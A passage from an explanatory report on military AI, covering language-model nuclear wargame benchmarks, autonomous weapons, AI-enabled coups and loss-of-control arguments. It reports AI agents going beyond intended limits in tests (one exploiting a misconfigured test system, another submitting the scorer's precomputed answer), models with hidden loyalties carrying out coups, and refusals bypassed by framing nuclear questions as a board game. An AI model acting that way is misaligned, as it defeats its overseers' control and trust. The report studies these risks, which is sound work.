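*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a different method and reached a much less alarming result. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, and Scale AI, which Rivera and colleagues mention among the companies building military decision systems for the US government. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the team gave them to eight models as multiple-choice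 questions. Asking each version of a question five times produced about 380,000 answers. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers on escalation. Nuclear threats were far more common, and the share of answers that chose either a threat or use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM.

Part of the gap between 95% and 2% arises because a low rate per decision adds up over a long crisis. A game in Payne's tournament lasted about 16 turns, so the two players made about 31 decisions between them. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would see at least one use. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the rules, the differences between the models, and the way earlier escalation in a game worsens the situation in which each turn starts.

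Only one of these comparisons, *Human vs. Machine* (2024), involved people. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues ran a crisis game set near the Taiwan Strait with 214 national-security experts in 48 teams, then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate similar teams. The players advised the US president about a carrier group facing a crowd of small Chinese militia boats. In the second half of the game, an AI-enabled American weapon misfired and caused casualties among the militia. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 matched the experts' frequency on 16, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the more capable models were less like the experts.

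Payne summarises this study as showing that language models were significantly more aggressive than people. Lamparth and colleagues write more cautiously that the models can be more aggressive. In the first half of the game, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing than the experts to use the new weapon for automated targeting, but all three models also more strongly preferred to hold fire unless fired upon.

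The simulated advisers in the same study barely disagreed with one another, a less famous result that may matter more for real advice. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony". Telling a model that its players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to what the team did. A president who asked such a model to simulate a debate among advisers would get one opinion presented as several.

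### How far the answers move

The most consistent finding across the experiments is that the models' answers are unstable. Jensen and colleagues ran each escalation question five times and got the same answer in all five runs only 43% of the time. On 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An aide who asked once would not know whether the model would give a different answer the next time, and one who wanted a particular answer could keep asking until the model gave it.

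The models' answers also change with details that should matter little or not at all. When Payne set no deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game against the other two models. In scenarios with a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75% of the time. The deadlines came with different storylines, so time pressure may not explain the whole change. But GPT-5.2 would have seemed cautious if it had been tested only in the games without deadlines.

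The language a model uses can also affect whether it launches a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country that could destroy a defenceless rival. In a version where the country was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and none of the Japanese ones. In a further test, Touchent kept the question in English but told the model which language to reason in. It launched in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese.

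Five of the nine models in this study launched in most runs, whatever the language, but those rates reveal little about a real crisis because Touchent designed the game so that launching always won and the rival could never retaliate. The more revealing finding is that several models refused when asked directly about nuclear use, but all nine answered when the question was presented as a move in an academic board game. Safeguards that depend on how someone phrases a question won't stop a military planner, who has every reason to phrase it as an exercise.

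The models' answers also vary with the country they represent. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. This difference could be reasonable, because states have different nuclear doctrines and the models often cited them. But *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an earlier test, not specifically about nuclear weapons, in which models were especially aggressive when they played the United States. The rankings of both countries and models seem to depend on the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, was among the less forceful models on escalation, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven.

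Inconsistent advice in simulated play, and the chance that a model which passes one test will fail another, are good reasons not to rely on a model in a crisis. But these simulations can't establish how often a model would give dangerous advice in a real command post. The armed forces would use a specially configured system with its own documents and instructions, and its users would ask follow-up questions and know that real people might die. Multiple-choice tests also leave out much of what advisers do. When Jensen and colleagues added a "None of the above" option, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them.

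None of these experiments measured whether a model's advice changes a leader's decisions, which is the link that matters most. People might ignore a model that recommended a nuclear threat, or the recommendation might make a threat seem normal to consider. Jensen and colleagues worry about the second possibility and list studies of people working with models among the research still to do. League and Dawson's uncertainty about what causes escalation in such games applies here too. Escalation will be difficult to fix if nobody can tell whether it comes from the model, the rules or the wording.

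*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concludes that no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. The experiments support this. They can identify a model that escalates, but even 1,000 calm answers would be weak evidence of how a model would act in a real crisis.

### More warning or fewer hiding places

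Some strategists think AI could make nuclear forces safer, but they mostly mean different tools from the ones in these games. A paper by NTI concludes that using AI to improve decision-support tools and make communications more reliable is relatively low in risk and likely to be stabilising, though it recommends more research first. Reliable communications matter because a leader who trusts that orders will still reach the missile crews after a strike can wait to confirm that an attack is real, rather than having to decide before the warheads land.

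Better warning could also give leaders more time. If software spotted preparations for an attack hours before launch, they could telephone the other side. Software that recognized sunlight reflected off clouds would have kept the 1983 false alarm from reaching Petrov. In the invented example, eliminating 99 of every 100 false alarms raised the share of alarms that were real from 1% to 50%, which is still not enough to justify a launch. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that improved detection could strengthen deterrence if governments manage hazards such as automation bias, false statements generated by AI, and software flaws that an enemy could exploit.

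The main technical obstacle is the lack of real attacks to learn from. Engineers would have to train the software on missile tests, space launches and simulations. It might do very well on those and still fail when an enemy did something the simulations had not included. If AI cut the time needed to assess a possible attack from five minutes to one, a president would gain four minutes to think, but an enemy with faster weapons could eliminate that gain.

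Opponents worry most about AI that could find hidden nuclear missiles. Nuclear deterrence depends on the ability to launch a *second strike* after absorbing an attack. States protect that ability by hiding some missiles in submarines or on trucks that keep moving. AI could help a rival search satellite images and sonar recordings for them. SIPRI warns that autonomy in systems able to attack nuclear forces could undermine stability by threatening second-strike forces.

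Suppose a country has 20 mobile missile launchers, and its rival can find and destroy each one with a probability of 90%. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that the rival destroys all 20 is 0.9 to the 20th power, or 12%. If better tracking raises the probability for each launcher to 99%, the chance of destroying them all rises to 82%. A modest improvement in tracking can therefore make a reckless attack tempting. If the threatened country merely suspects that its rival is getting close to this capability, it may spread its launchers out, prepare to fire at the first warning, or give local commanders permission to launch, all of which make a false alarm more dangerous.

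The threatened country can also respond in safer ways, such as using decoys or adding launchers, and AI could help it learn when satellites are overhead. Even with an 82% chance of success, the attacker would face an 18% risk of nuclear retaliation. Horowitz's caution about drawing conclusions on nuclear stability seems right here, because nobody outside the governments concerned knows how well anyone can track a submarine.

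One way to sort these uses of AI is by whether a country would be safer if its rival had them. A rival with fewer false alarms and more reliable communications is less likely to start a war by mistake, which benefits both sides, but a rival that can find hidden submarines is a threat. The same technology often has both effects. Satellites that track a missile truck to give early warning of a launch also provide its location for an attack. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023), a study for the US State Department, likewise concluded that AI could increase or decrease nuclear risk.

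### Who works on nuclear AI

Security scholars and catastrophic-risk researchers work together more closely on this subject than on any other in military AI. The Future of Life Institute funded a meeting on AI in nuclear command that the Federation of American Scientists held in February 2025, and the two organisations partnered on another in February 2026. The Federation describes these meetings in *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025) and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). The team that compared experts with language models included people from Stanford's Center for AI Safety and from a wargaming programme at the Hoover Institution.

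Security scholars and catastrophic-risk researchers can cooperate on this issue without accepting each other's more disputed beliefs. A security scholar can fear a faulty warning system while doubting that AI will ever seize power. Nuclear war is a catastrophe under any definition, so it concerns catastrophic-risk researchers even if they are indifferent to the military balance in Asia. Both groups are used to thinking about failures that are very unlikely and very bad. The remedies they discuss, such as tougher testing and a human decision on launch, also leave existing arsenals in place, so officials can discuss them without first agreeing to disarm.

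Humanitarian organisations mostly took up nuclear AI later. Their campaign began with weapons that select individual victims, and the CCW, where they have done much of their lobbying, deals with conventional weapons.

Many rights advocates also want to abolish nuclear weapons, and they may see little point in helping governments run nuclear arsenals more carefully. Their argument from dignity gives them less reason than the other groups to care whether a human or a machine gives the order. A nuclear warhead kills people across a city without anyone having considered them as individuals, even if a well-informed human decides to launch it.

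## The catastrophic-risk case: mass killing, seizure of power and loss of control

A nuclear weapon lets a handful of people kill most of a city's population, and its owners guard it closely for that reason. Some catastrophic-risk researchers fear that small autonomous weapons could give many more people a similar power at a much lower price. Others are more afraid of a ruler whose army can't disobey him, or of armed machines that nobody can call off. People who accept one of these arguments often doubt the others. Mass killing might need only cheap weapons with simple software, while a robot coup or a loss of control would mostly require AI that can do the work of a soldier or an officer.

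### Killing without soldiers

In the World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016), Stuart Russell argued that autonomous weapons matter strategically mainly because they are scalable, rather than because they might outfight soldiers. By scalable he meant that an owner can do more harm just by having more of them. Rifles aren't scalable in this sense, because each one needs someone to fire it. If each soldier in a massacre killed 20 people, killing 100,000 would take 5,000 soldiers, and somebody would have to recruit them, command them and keep them willing. A few people could launch 100,000 autonomous weapons. Walsh, Russell and Tegmark warned in *Why we really should ban autonomous weapons* that the attackers might also stay anonymous, which would make it hard to deter them by threatening retaliation.

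Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, defines a weapon of mass destruction as one that lets a single person kill many people with very little support from others (*Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, 2020). He estimates that near-future technology could reduce the cost of small anti-personnel weapons to about $400 per death, including delivery and assuming half of them fail. Killing 100,000 people would then cost $40 million. A nuclear warhead costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, on top of billions for the programme that develops it.

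Unlike a nuclear bomb, such weapons would leave buildings standing and could spare children or the wounded. Aguirre thinks these apparent advantages make mass killing more likely, because an attacker could target an ethnic group or a list of individuals and would find the killing easier to justify.

His price per death depends on how many weapons arrive, how many get past any defences and how many then find a victim. Suppose that someone launches 100,000 weapons, each able to kill one person. All the figures in this table are invented:

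| Situation | Arrive | Get past defences | Kill someone | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete surprise, no defences | 80% | 100% | 50% | 40,000 |
| People take shelter | 80% | 100% | 10% | 8,000 |
| People take shelter and defences stop three-quarters | 80% | 25% | 10% | 2,000 |
| The same, but half of the deliveries also fail | 40% | 25% | 10% | 1,000 |

Aguirre assumes that each weapon and its delivery cost $200, so the attack costs $20 million in every scenario. That is $500 per death if the attack is a complete surprise and $20,000 per death if everything goes wrong for the attacker. In the second case, the attack would kill 1,000 people, which would still make it one of the worst terrorist attacks in history but a very poor substitute for a nuclear weapon.

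Defences might also be overwhelmed, a possibility left out of the table, where they always stop the same share of weapons. If they could stop at most 60,000 weapons, then 20,000 would get through if 80,000 arrived, and 100,000 if 160,000 arrived. Doubling the attack would multiply the number that got through by five. Whether these are weapons of mass destruction therefore depends on the strength of the attack relative to the defences, which autonomy alone doesn't determine.

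One critic who replied to Aguirre's post thought defence would be effective, because most people are in buildings or vehicles at any moment and news of an attack would spread quickly by phone. The critic also thought no armed group could make hundreds of thousands of such weapons. Aguirre called this analysis highly speculative and said it assumed little progress by the attackers. But he agreed that small states building or buying the weapons were a far greater danger than terrorists making their own, and added that weapons sold to states sometimes end up with armed groups.

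### The dispute over *Slaughterbots*

Russell and the Future of Life Institute had already taken the argument about scale to a much larger audience. In November 2017 they released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which an executive shows off palm-sized drones that recognise faces and kill. He boasts that a $25 million order could kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones to murder politicians and student activists. Delegates to the CCW talks in Geneva could watch the film at a screening that month, and it drew more than two million views within weeks.

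Paul Scharre, who had warned about runaway autonomous weapons himself, thought the film worked well as propaganda but, in his words, "fails miserably" as an argument for a ban. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he called its scenario science fiction. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes the four assumptions to which he objected:

- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
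- No effective defence against them exists.
- Governments can't keep military weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can carry out large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre judged these assumptions questionable at best. Governments were already working on ways to jam, trap and shoot down small drones, and he thought even chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. He accepted that terrorists could turn hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, but he saw this as a reason to doubt a ban, since no treaty could keep such common technology from them.

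Russell, Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied in January 2018. In a passage reproduced in *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), they argued that a few people could launch essentially unlimited numbers of weapons, calling this "an inescapable logical consequence of autonomy". They added that factories were already mass-producing the Switchblade, a small drone designed to attack people.

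The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Autonomy lets a few people launch a great many weapons, but Scharre mostly questioned who would build so many and what would happen after the launch. The Switchblade is some evidence that governments will buy small anti-personnel drones in quantity. Armies buy it to kill particular fighters chosen by an operator, so those purchases don't suggest that governments want to massacre civilians.

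Events since then have slightly supported each side. Russia and Ukraine have built millions of small attack drones, so mass production no longer looks far-fetched. But human pilots steer most of these drones, so using them in large numbers still takes many willing people. Both armies hang nets over roads to catch the drones, a defense similar to the chicken wire Scharre mentioned, yet the drones still kill large numbers of soldiers and civilians. Scharre's doubt about motives has held up best. No government is publicly known to have built a swarm for killing a city's population, and a government that wanted to threaten a city could already do so with missiles.

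Nicholas Weaver, a computer-security researcher who also runs a company developing cheap drones, accepts the film's warning but draws a different lesson from it. In *Lawfare*, he urges governments to fund research on anti-drone systems now, so that they can produce them quickly when needed. Aguirre also favours better defences, alongside a treaty. Such defences, if they worked, would help even against attackers who ignore treaties, but someone would have to install them nearly everywhere people gather.

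### An army that can't refuse

Seizing or keeping power, like fighting a war, takes willing soldiers. In August 1991 a coup by hardliners in Moscow against the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, collapsed after elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament. Refusal doesn't always stop a government. When a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, would not lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing in 1989, the government sent in other units under other commanders. But a plotter still has to worry that soldiers will refuse, and has to win over many people who could give the plot away.

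*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report from the research group Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, even in established democracies. It describes three ways for a very small group to take power:

- Political or military leaders replace human staff with AI systems loyal only to them.
- Developers build in a secret loyalty to themselves, for example in military robots that pass every security test and later carry out a coup.
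- A few officials get exclusive access to extremely capable AI and use it for strategy, cyberattacks and the design of new weapons.

Exclusive access to advanced AI could be enough for a coup without any autonomous weapons, at least at first. The danger from loyal machines depends on how much of its armed forces a country has automated. Plotters usually seize a few buildings in the capital and persuade everyone else that resistance is pointless, so one obedient robotic brigade in the right place might be enough. It would still have to hold off any human troops who opposed it, and it would rely on fuel, electricity and repairs from people who could go on strike. Today's drones could not guard a ministry for a month. Forethought is writing about AI more broadly capable than humans, so its argument is a reason for caution about automating an army, not evidence that a robot coup is possible now.

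Remote control would preserve more of the old check on power. A force of 10,000 piloted drones needs thousands of pilots, and some of them might refuse to fire on their compatriots. Banning autonomous weapons would therefore do more to prevent a coup than to keep wars from becoming easier, since much of that effect comes from removing the crew, which remote control already does. But the ban would have to apply inside a country in peacetime, as Human Rights Watch wants, and a ruler planning a coup might ignore the treaty.

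Engineers might try to build machines that refuse illegal orders. Aguirre points out that such a weapon might also disobey a lawful and urgent order, such as an order to stop, while one that can never disobey removes one of the barriers to atrocities. Forethought proposes giving AI systems rules against helping with coups, auditing them for hidden loyalties, and having governments buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. Using several suppliers makes it harder for one developer to corrupt the whole force, but it does little about a president with lawful command of all of it.

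A reader commenting on Aguirre's post argued that a global dictatorship that lasted indefinitely would count as an existential catastrophe even if few people died. If autonomous weapons let autocrats survive without popular support, the reader thought, that might be among the weapons' most troubling effects. But Aguirre wrote that it was unclear whether a greater capacity for violence against citizens would make such states more or less stable. The same weapons could help a rival general or an assassin.

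A human coup could also lead to AI taking power for itself. A commenter on the Forethought report observed that anyone who used AI to seize a country would have to trust the AI, and couldn't easily use other people to keep it in check. If the AI had goals of its own, the plotter would have given it an ideal opportunity to pursue them. The commenter also found some hope in this scenario, because an AI that took over a country and then handed power to whoever ordered the takeover would have shown remarkable obedience.

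### Handing over control

States might also give up control of their weapons without any plot, because they fear losing a war. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), from the Center for AI Safety, is an early and influential statement of this view. It argues that autonomous weapons are not necessarily a catastrophe in themselves but could be an "on-ramp" to several kinds of catastrophe. In the paper's account, the pressure for speed that worries security scholars eventually leads armed forces to hand decisions to machines, because people can no longer assess events in time. The paper cites MonsterMind, an American programme revealed by a leak in 2014, as a precedent. MonsterMind was meant to block cyberattacks automatically, and the leak suggested that it might one day strike back without human approval.

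Hendrycks and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which military leaders think more autonomous weapons would bring a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI, which could mean human extinction, while holding back would bring a 99% chance of losing a war. They argue that rational leaders may prefer the 10% risk, because people fighting a war often see it as a struggle for survival.

How reasonable the choice is depends on how bad defeat would be. If the weapons guaranteed victory, a leader weighing just the two risks would accept the bargain only if defeat seemed more than about a tenth as bad as extinction. Most citizens would probably find that comparison absurd, but a dictator who expected to die in a defeat might not.

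The bargain looks much worse once the rival makes it too. Suppose that each country has a 50% chance of losing whether both field the weapons or neither does. If each country also creates a separate 10% chance of extinction by fielding them, the combined chance of extinction is 19%, and neither country has improved its odds of winning. As one reader pointed out to Aguirre, recognising this wouldn't be enough to stop them, because each country would still need some assurance that the other would hold back.

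Leaders may also be wrong about the 99%. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that states are *inviting* AI into decisions about war because they perceive threats that the companies selling the tools may have exaggerated. It adds that the AI race may be more rhetoric than reality. If so, a government could take the risk to avoid a defeat that was never likely.

Armed forces would probably hand over control to machines gradually. In October 2025 Scharre told the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that they are automating one task at a time, from finding targets to presenting them to decision-makers, much as carmakers are moving step by step towards self-driving cars. He expects it to be decades before war becomes too fast for people to follow. That leaves time to change course, but each step may seem too small to prompt anyone to do so.

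"Loss of control" can also mean that an AI system starts pursuing goals that nobody gave it. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) argues that this prospect is more disturbing because armed forces are considering AI for weapons, and claims that autonomous weapons without responsible human oversight are enough to pose an existential threat. That claim is too strong for the weapons that exist now. An unsupervised Harpy might destroy the wrong radar, but it has no goals of its own and can't do anything else. The path described in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) is more plausible because it requires people to put highly capable AI models in charge of critical systems and then lose control of those models. In that scenario, the general AI that runs a fleet matters much more than the recognition software in each drone.

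Runaway machines would also face practical limits. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) points out that weapons nobody controls still need fuel, ammunition and maintenance, which limits the damage they can do before they run out. The paper compares the result to an industrial accident and treats military AI agents that attack computer networks, which need no ammunition, as the greater threat. The need for supplies is a good objection to the idea that rogue drones could conquer the world on their own. It is a weaker objection to the idea that a short burst of violence could start a war between nuclear powers, because people would then carry on the war themselves.

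In tests, AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, have already gone outside the limits their developers intended. OpenAI's 2024 system card for its o1 model describes a hacking exercise in which the target computer had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured part of the test system and used it to start a modified copy of the target, which printed the answer. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model, when asked to write a fast program, instead found and submitted the answer that the scoring software had already computed.

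These incidents support one premise of the loss-of-control argument, which is that even the developers of highly capable AI can fail to keep it within its intended limits. An agent with a harmless goal may reach it by means nobody foresaw. If a general put such agents in charge of weapons, they could pursue the goal they were given through attacks the general did not expect.

But the incidents reveal little about autonomous weapons. The agents, none of which controlled a weapon, found ways around obstacles in computer tests, whereas a typical autonomous weapon can't plan. The incidents also don't show that armed forces would give such agents weapons, which is the other premise of the argument. They could even make that less likely, if officers who read about them became more reluctant to trust AI.

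### How high to rank the danger

Aguirre wrote his post because he had the impression that parts of the effective altruism movement didn't think autonomous weapons mattered much. People in this movement try to do the most good with limited money and time, and many of them work on catastrophic risk. They are used to comparing dangers to decide which deserve more attention, and autonomous weapons often rank low.

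An engineered pathogen can spread from person to person on its own, while each weapon in the hypothetical attack could kill only once. At Aguirre's figure of $400 per death, killing all eight billion people would cost $3.2 trillion, roughly what the world spends on its armed forces in a year, even if nobody hid or fought back. One contributor to the discussion thought that unless autonomous weapons could replicate themselves, they would threaten a global catastrophe mainly by escalating a conflict into nuclear war, at least in the medium term.

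*Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* reaches a similar conclusion. It identifies four conditions under which autonomous weapons could become a global catastrophic risk:

- Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking, arrives late compared with narrower AI and manufacturing.
- Drones become extremely cheap, at less than a dollar each.
- Defences fall behind.
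- Armed forces come to see swarms as a strategic weapon for killing civilians.

The price condition is a hundred times more demanding than Aguirre's assumption of $100 per weapon. The AGI condition explains why many researchers prefer to work on misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with those of its makers. They expect AGI, if it comes soon, to matter far more than any swarm, and an AI able to overpower humanity might not need weapons that armies had already built. The article concludes that swarms alone are unlikely to cause extinction, though autonomous weapons could contribute to it.

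Simmons-Edler and colleagues reply, in effect, that autonomous weapons deserve more attention because the danger they pose is nearer than that of a superintelligence and depends on fewer assumptions about how technology will develop. This is a good reason to think the danger is more likely, at least in the short run, but not that it is as large. Some catastrophic-risk researchers care so much about extinction that they would rather reduce a small chance of it than a large chance of a lesser disaster.

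Aguirre's case for prioritizing autonomous weapons depends heavily on the risk of nuclear war. He cites estimates that put the chance of a nuclear war between major powers in the next few decades at between 0.5% and 20%, and assumes it would kill between one and seven billion people in its first year. If autonomous weapons raised that chance by a tenth of its value, the expected number of deaths would rise by between 500,000 and 150 million. His critic answered that automation would save about 650,000 lives over three decades if it cut the 87,000 annual deaths in ordinary wars by a quarter.

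A tiny increase in the risk of nuclear war would cancel that benefit. With the critic's middle values, a 10% chance of a war that kills four billion people, the chance would only have to rise to about 10.02%, a change too small for anyone to detect. If autonomous weapons lowered the chance by the same amount, the calculation would favour building them. The calculation is therefore a reason for researchers to care about the effect on nuclear war, but it isn't evidence that the risk would rise or fall. The critic came to agree that nuclear escalation mattered much more than some of the direct effects, but thought Aguirre's 10% increase too pessimistic and expected incidents to escalate less often if fewer people died at the start.

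Other researchers also rank nuclear risks above swarms. In a chapter on military AI and global catastrophic risk, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke argue that combining military AI with nuclear weapons has a significantly higher potential for global catastrophe than autonomous weapons do. In *AI in military decision-making*, written for the Global Challenges Foundation's annual report on catastrophic risks, Garcia (2025) calls the integration of AI into nuclear command the most serious long-term risk.

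Aguirre also hopes that an agreement on autonomous weapons would give states practice for governing AGI. Both problems involve rival states, secrecy, pressure to hurry and machines that people can't fully predict. He thought an early success would be easiest with autonomous weapons, because they were unpopular and few companies yet made money from the kinds that a treaty might ban. His critic wondered whether the landmine treaty had taught anybody anything about AGI, and expected defence companies to become a powerful lobby. Aguirre considered the Biological Weapons Convention a better model than the landmine treaty. The critic's prediction about industry looks better now than it did in 2020, because the major powers are planning large uncrewed forces. But if states fail to agree on weapons that most of the public dislikes, they may conclude that agreement on AGI is hopeless.

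Some sceptics object to the remedy more than to the ranking. Bogosian, in *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, argued that effective altruists should not work for a ban. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Aguirre's post, *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk*, complained that the Future of Life Institute assumed some legislation in this area must be good, and thought it plausible that all of it would be bad. Aguirre's post argues that several provisions would help, but much of it is about the size of the danger, and a large danger doesn't guarantee that a treaty would reduce it.

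Funders can't pay for everything, so they have to take a position on these disputes. Founders Pledge, a charity that guides entrepreneurs' donations, has to consider where extra money would make a difference as well as how bad each danger is. Its *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* says military AI could raise the risk of other disasters, including war between great powers and nuclear instability, and describes the field as under-studied and under-funded. Its *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* argues that military AI should be a major priority for grantmakers, partly because officials who have little patience for general discussions of AI safety may listen when national security is at stake.

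## The case for military autonomy and against a special ban

Officials who worry about national security often conclude that their country needs more autonomy in its weapons, and a number of lawyers and roboticists agree. Some think autonomous weapons could make war less cruel. Others accept that the weapons are dangerous but expect a special ban to fail, or to leave law-abiding countries weaker than their enemies.

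Their case rests on five claims, and the support for them varies a good deal:

| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Autonomy can reduce civilian deaths | Expected performance |
| Jamming makes remote control unreliable | Demonstrated performance in Ukraine, mostly with targets that a person chose |
| Defence against missiles and swarms needs machine speed | Demonstrated performance against missiles, expected performance against large swarms |
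| Restraint binds only those who comply | A judgement about rivals |
| A ban would catch useful defensive weapons | The wording of the particular ban |

### Machines without fear or revenge

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, begins with how people behave in war. He cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17% thought troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents.

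A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may have seconds to decide whether an approaching car carries a bomb or a family. A robot has no life to protect, so it could let the car come closer and risk being blown up. It also wouldn't want revenge for a dead friend, and it might report abuses by the soldiers beside it. Arkin told an audience at the Naval Postgraduate School that such machines would sometimes fail, but would be a success if they made fewer mistakes than people.

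Arkin also designed software, the "ethical governor", to check a robot's decision to fire before the weapon fires. The governor blocks any shot that breaks a rule taken from the law of war or the robot's orders. If no rule forbids the shot, the governor checks that the orders require it, then picks the weapon and aiming point that would do the least harm to civilians. His team demonstrated this in simulations. The governor can apply a rule against shooting civilians only if something else has correctly identified them, which is the hard part on a real battlefield.

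Arkin's proposal is narrower than his reputation suggests. He calls the present level of civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable" but says he is not in favour of lethal autonomous weapons as such. He would confine them to high-intensity wars between states and to specialised missions, such as clearing rooms or guarding the demilitarised zone between the Koreas. He has also supported a moratorium until the weapons are shown to perform well enough. He and the ICRC both want to limit these weapons to settings with few civilians, though the ICRC would ban room-clearing robots because they target people.

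The Iraq survey is good evidence that soldiers can be a danger to civilians, but it can't show that robots would be safer. Fear and anger also explain only some civilian deaths. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, an American strike on a school in Minab killed an estimated 120 children. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, outdated data had reportedly labelled the school as a military facility. A machine without fear or anger would have made the same mistake with the same data, unless its own sensors identified the school in time. A robot's restraint also depends on whether its owner is willing to lose it, and an army running short of robots might program them to shoot first.

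There is no good public comparison of autonomous weapons with soldiers doing the same job. The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two of the best-known opponents of a ban, conceded in The New Republic's *Armed Robots* that nobody could say with certainty how much automation would reduce the harm of war. They thought it would be wrong to forbid research before finding out. That is a reasonable defence of research, but fielding the weapons requires evidence that the benefit exists, and even good evidence would not answer the dignity objection.

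### When the link fails

Jamming, which has driven development in Ukraine, can cut a drone off from its pilot, and so can hills and distance. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that armies therefore need weapons that can plan a route, navigate without satellites, find a target and choose how to strike it. They also cite labour, since a strike by one small piloted drone takes three to six people, including someone to watch the sensors and an engineer to prepare the explosive. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month.

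The battlefield evidence for some autonomy is strong. In an earlier paper, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of attack drones from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, the number of drones an army needs for each hit falls from about seven to fewer than one and a half. This estimate doesn't come from a controlled trial, but even a much smaller gain would matter to a unit short of drones.

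These figures mostly concern drones that lock on to a target the pilot has marked. Locking on alone falls outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, so a ban could leave this benefit in place. Russia and Ukraine also avoid jamming by flying drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands without radio. The cable limits range and can snag, and each drone still needs a pilot.

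Some targets still require a weapon that selects them itself, such as a mobile rocket launcher that moves after the link is lost. How well any existing weapon does this is unclear. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, although Russia has come closest. But later in the same paper they write that Russia is already fielding "fully autonomous systems", for which they give no success rates.

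### Seconds to respond

Missile defence has the best record of any autonomous weapon. Rough numbers show when a person would be too slow to approve each shot. Suppose that an officer needs eight seconds to examine one incoming object and approve a shot at it. The distances and speeds here are invented but plausible:

| Attack | First seen at | Speed | Time to impact | Approvals possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
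| Fast anti-ship missiles | 28 km | 700 m/s | 40 seconds | 5 |
| Long-range attack drones | 10 km | 50 m/s | 200 seconds | 25 |
| Small drones near the front | 1 km | 25 m/s | 40 seconds | 5 |

Ten missiles arriving together would overwhelm the officer. A hundred long-range drones would too, but four officers could handle them, so an army could defend against these drones by adding people rather than removing them. Bondar and Mande count about 5,300 Russian long-range drones launched at Ukrainian cities in October 2025, or roughly 170 a day, spread over a large country and many crews. The argument for machine speed is much stronger for a ship under missile attack or a vehicle surrounded by small drones than for air defence in general.

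Even defensive weapons that target only objects can kill people by mistake. In Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries misidentified two friendly aircraft as missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. Militaries kept the Patriot because its protection seemed worth the risk, and few of their critics want to ban it.

### Rivals who might not comply

President Trump wrote in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) that America's competitors were deploying autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". Bondar and Mande likewise describe Russia as free of the ethical and regulatory limits that restrain the West. If they are right, a treaty might disarm only the countries that least needed one, especially since inspectors could hardly tell whether a drone's software obeyed the rules.

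Recent history gives this argument some support. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland began leaving the humanitarian treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. They had complied with it for years, but they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined, and decided that continuing to comply was too dangerous.

But some bans survive cheating. Syria used chemical weapons after joining the convention against them, and most other countries didn't respond by making their own, because a chemical arsenal would have gained them little. Whether a ban on autonomous weapons would last therefore depends on how much a country could gain by cheating, and nobody outside a few defence ministries can say much about that. Rivals' intentions are no easier to estimate. The claim may well be right, but it only gives a reason to distrust a treaty and doesn't show that the weapons are safe.

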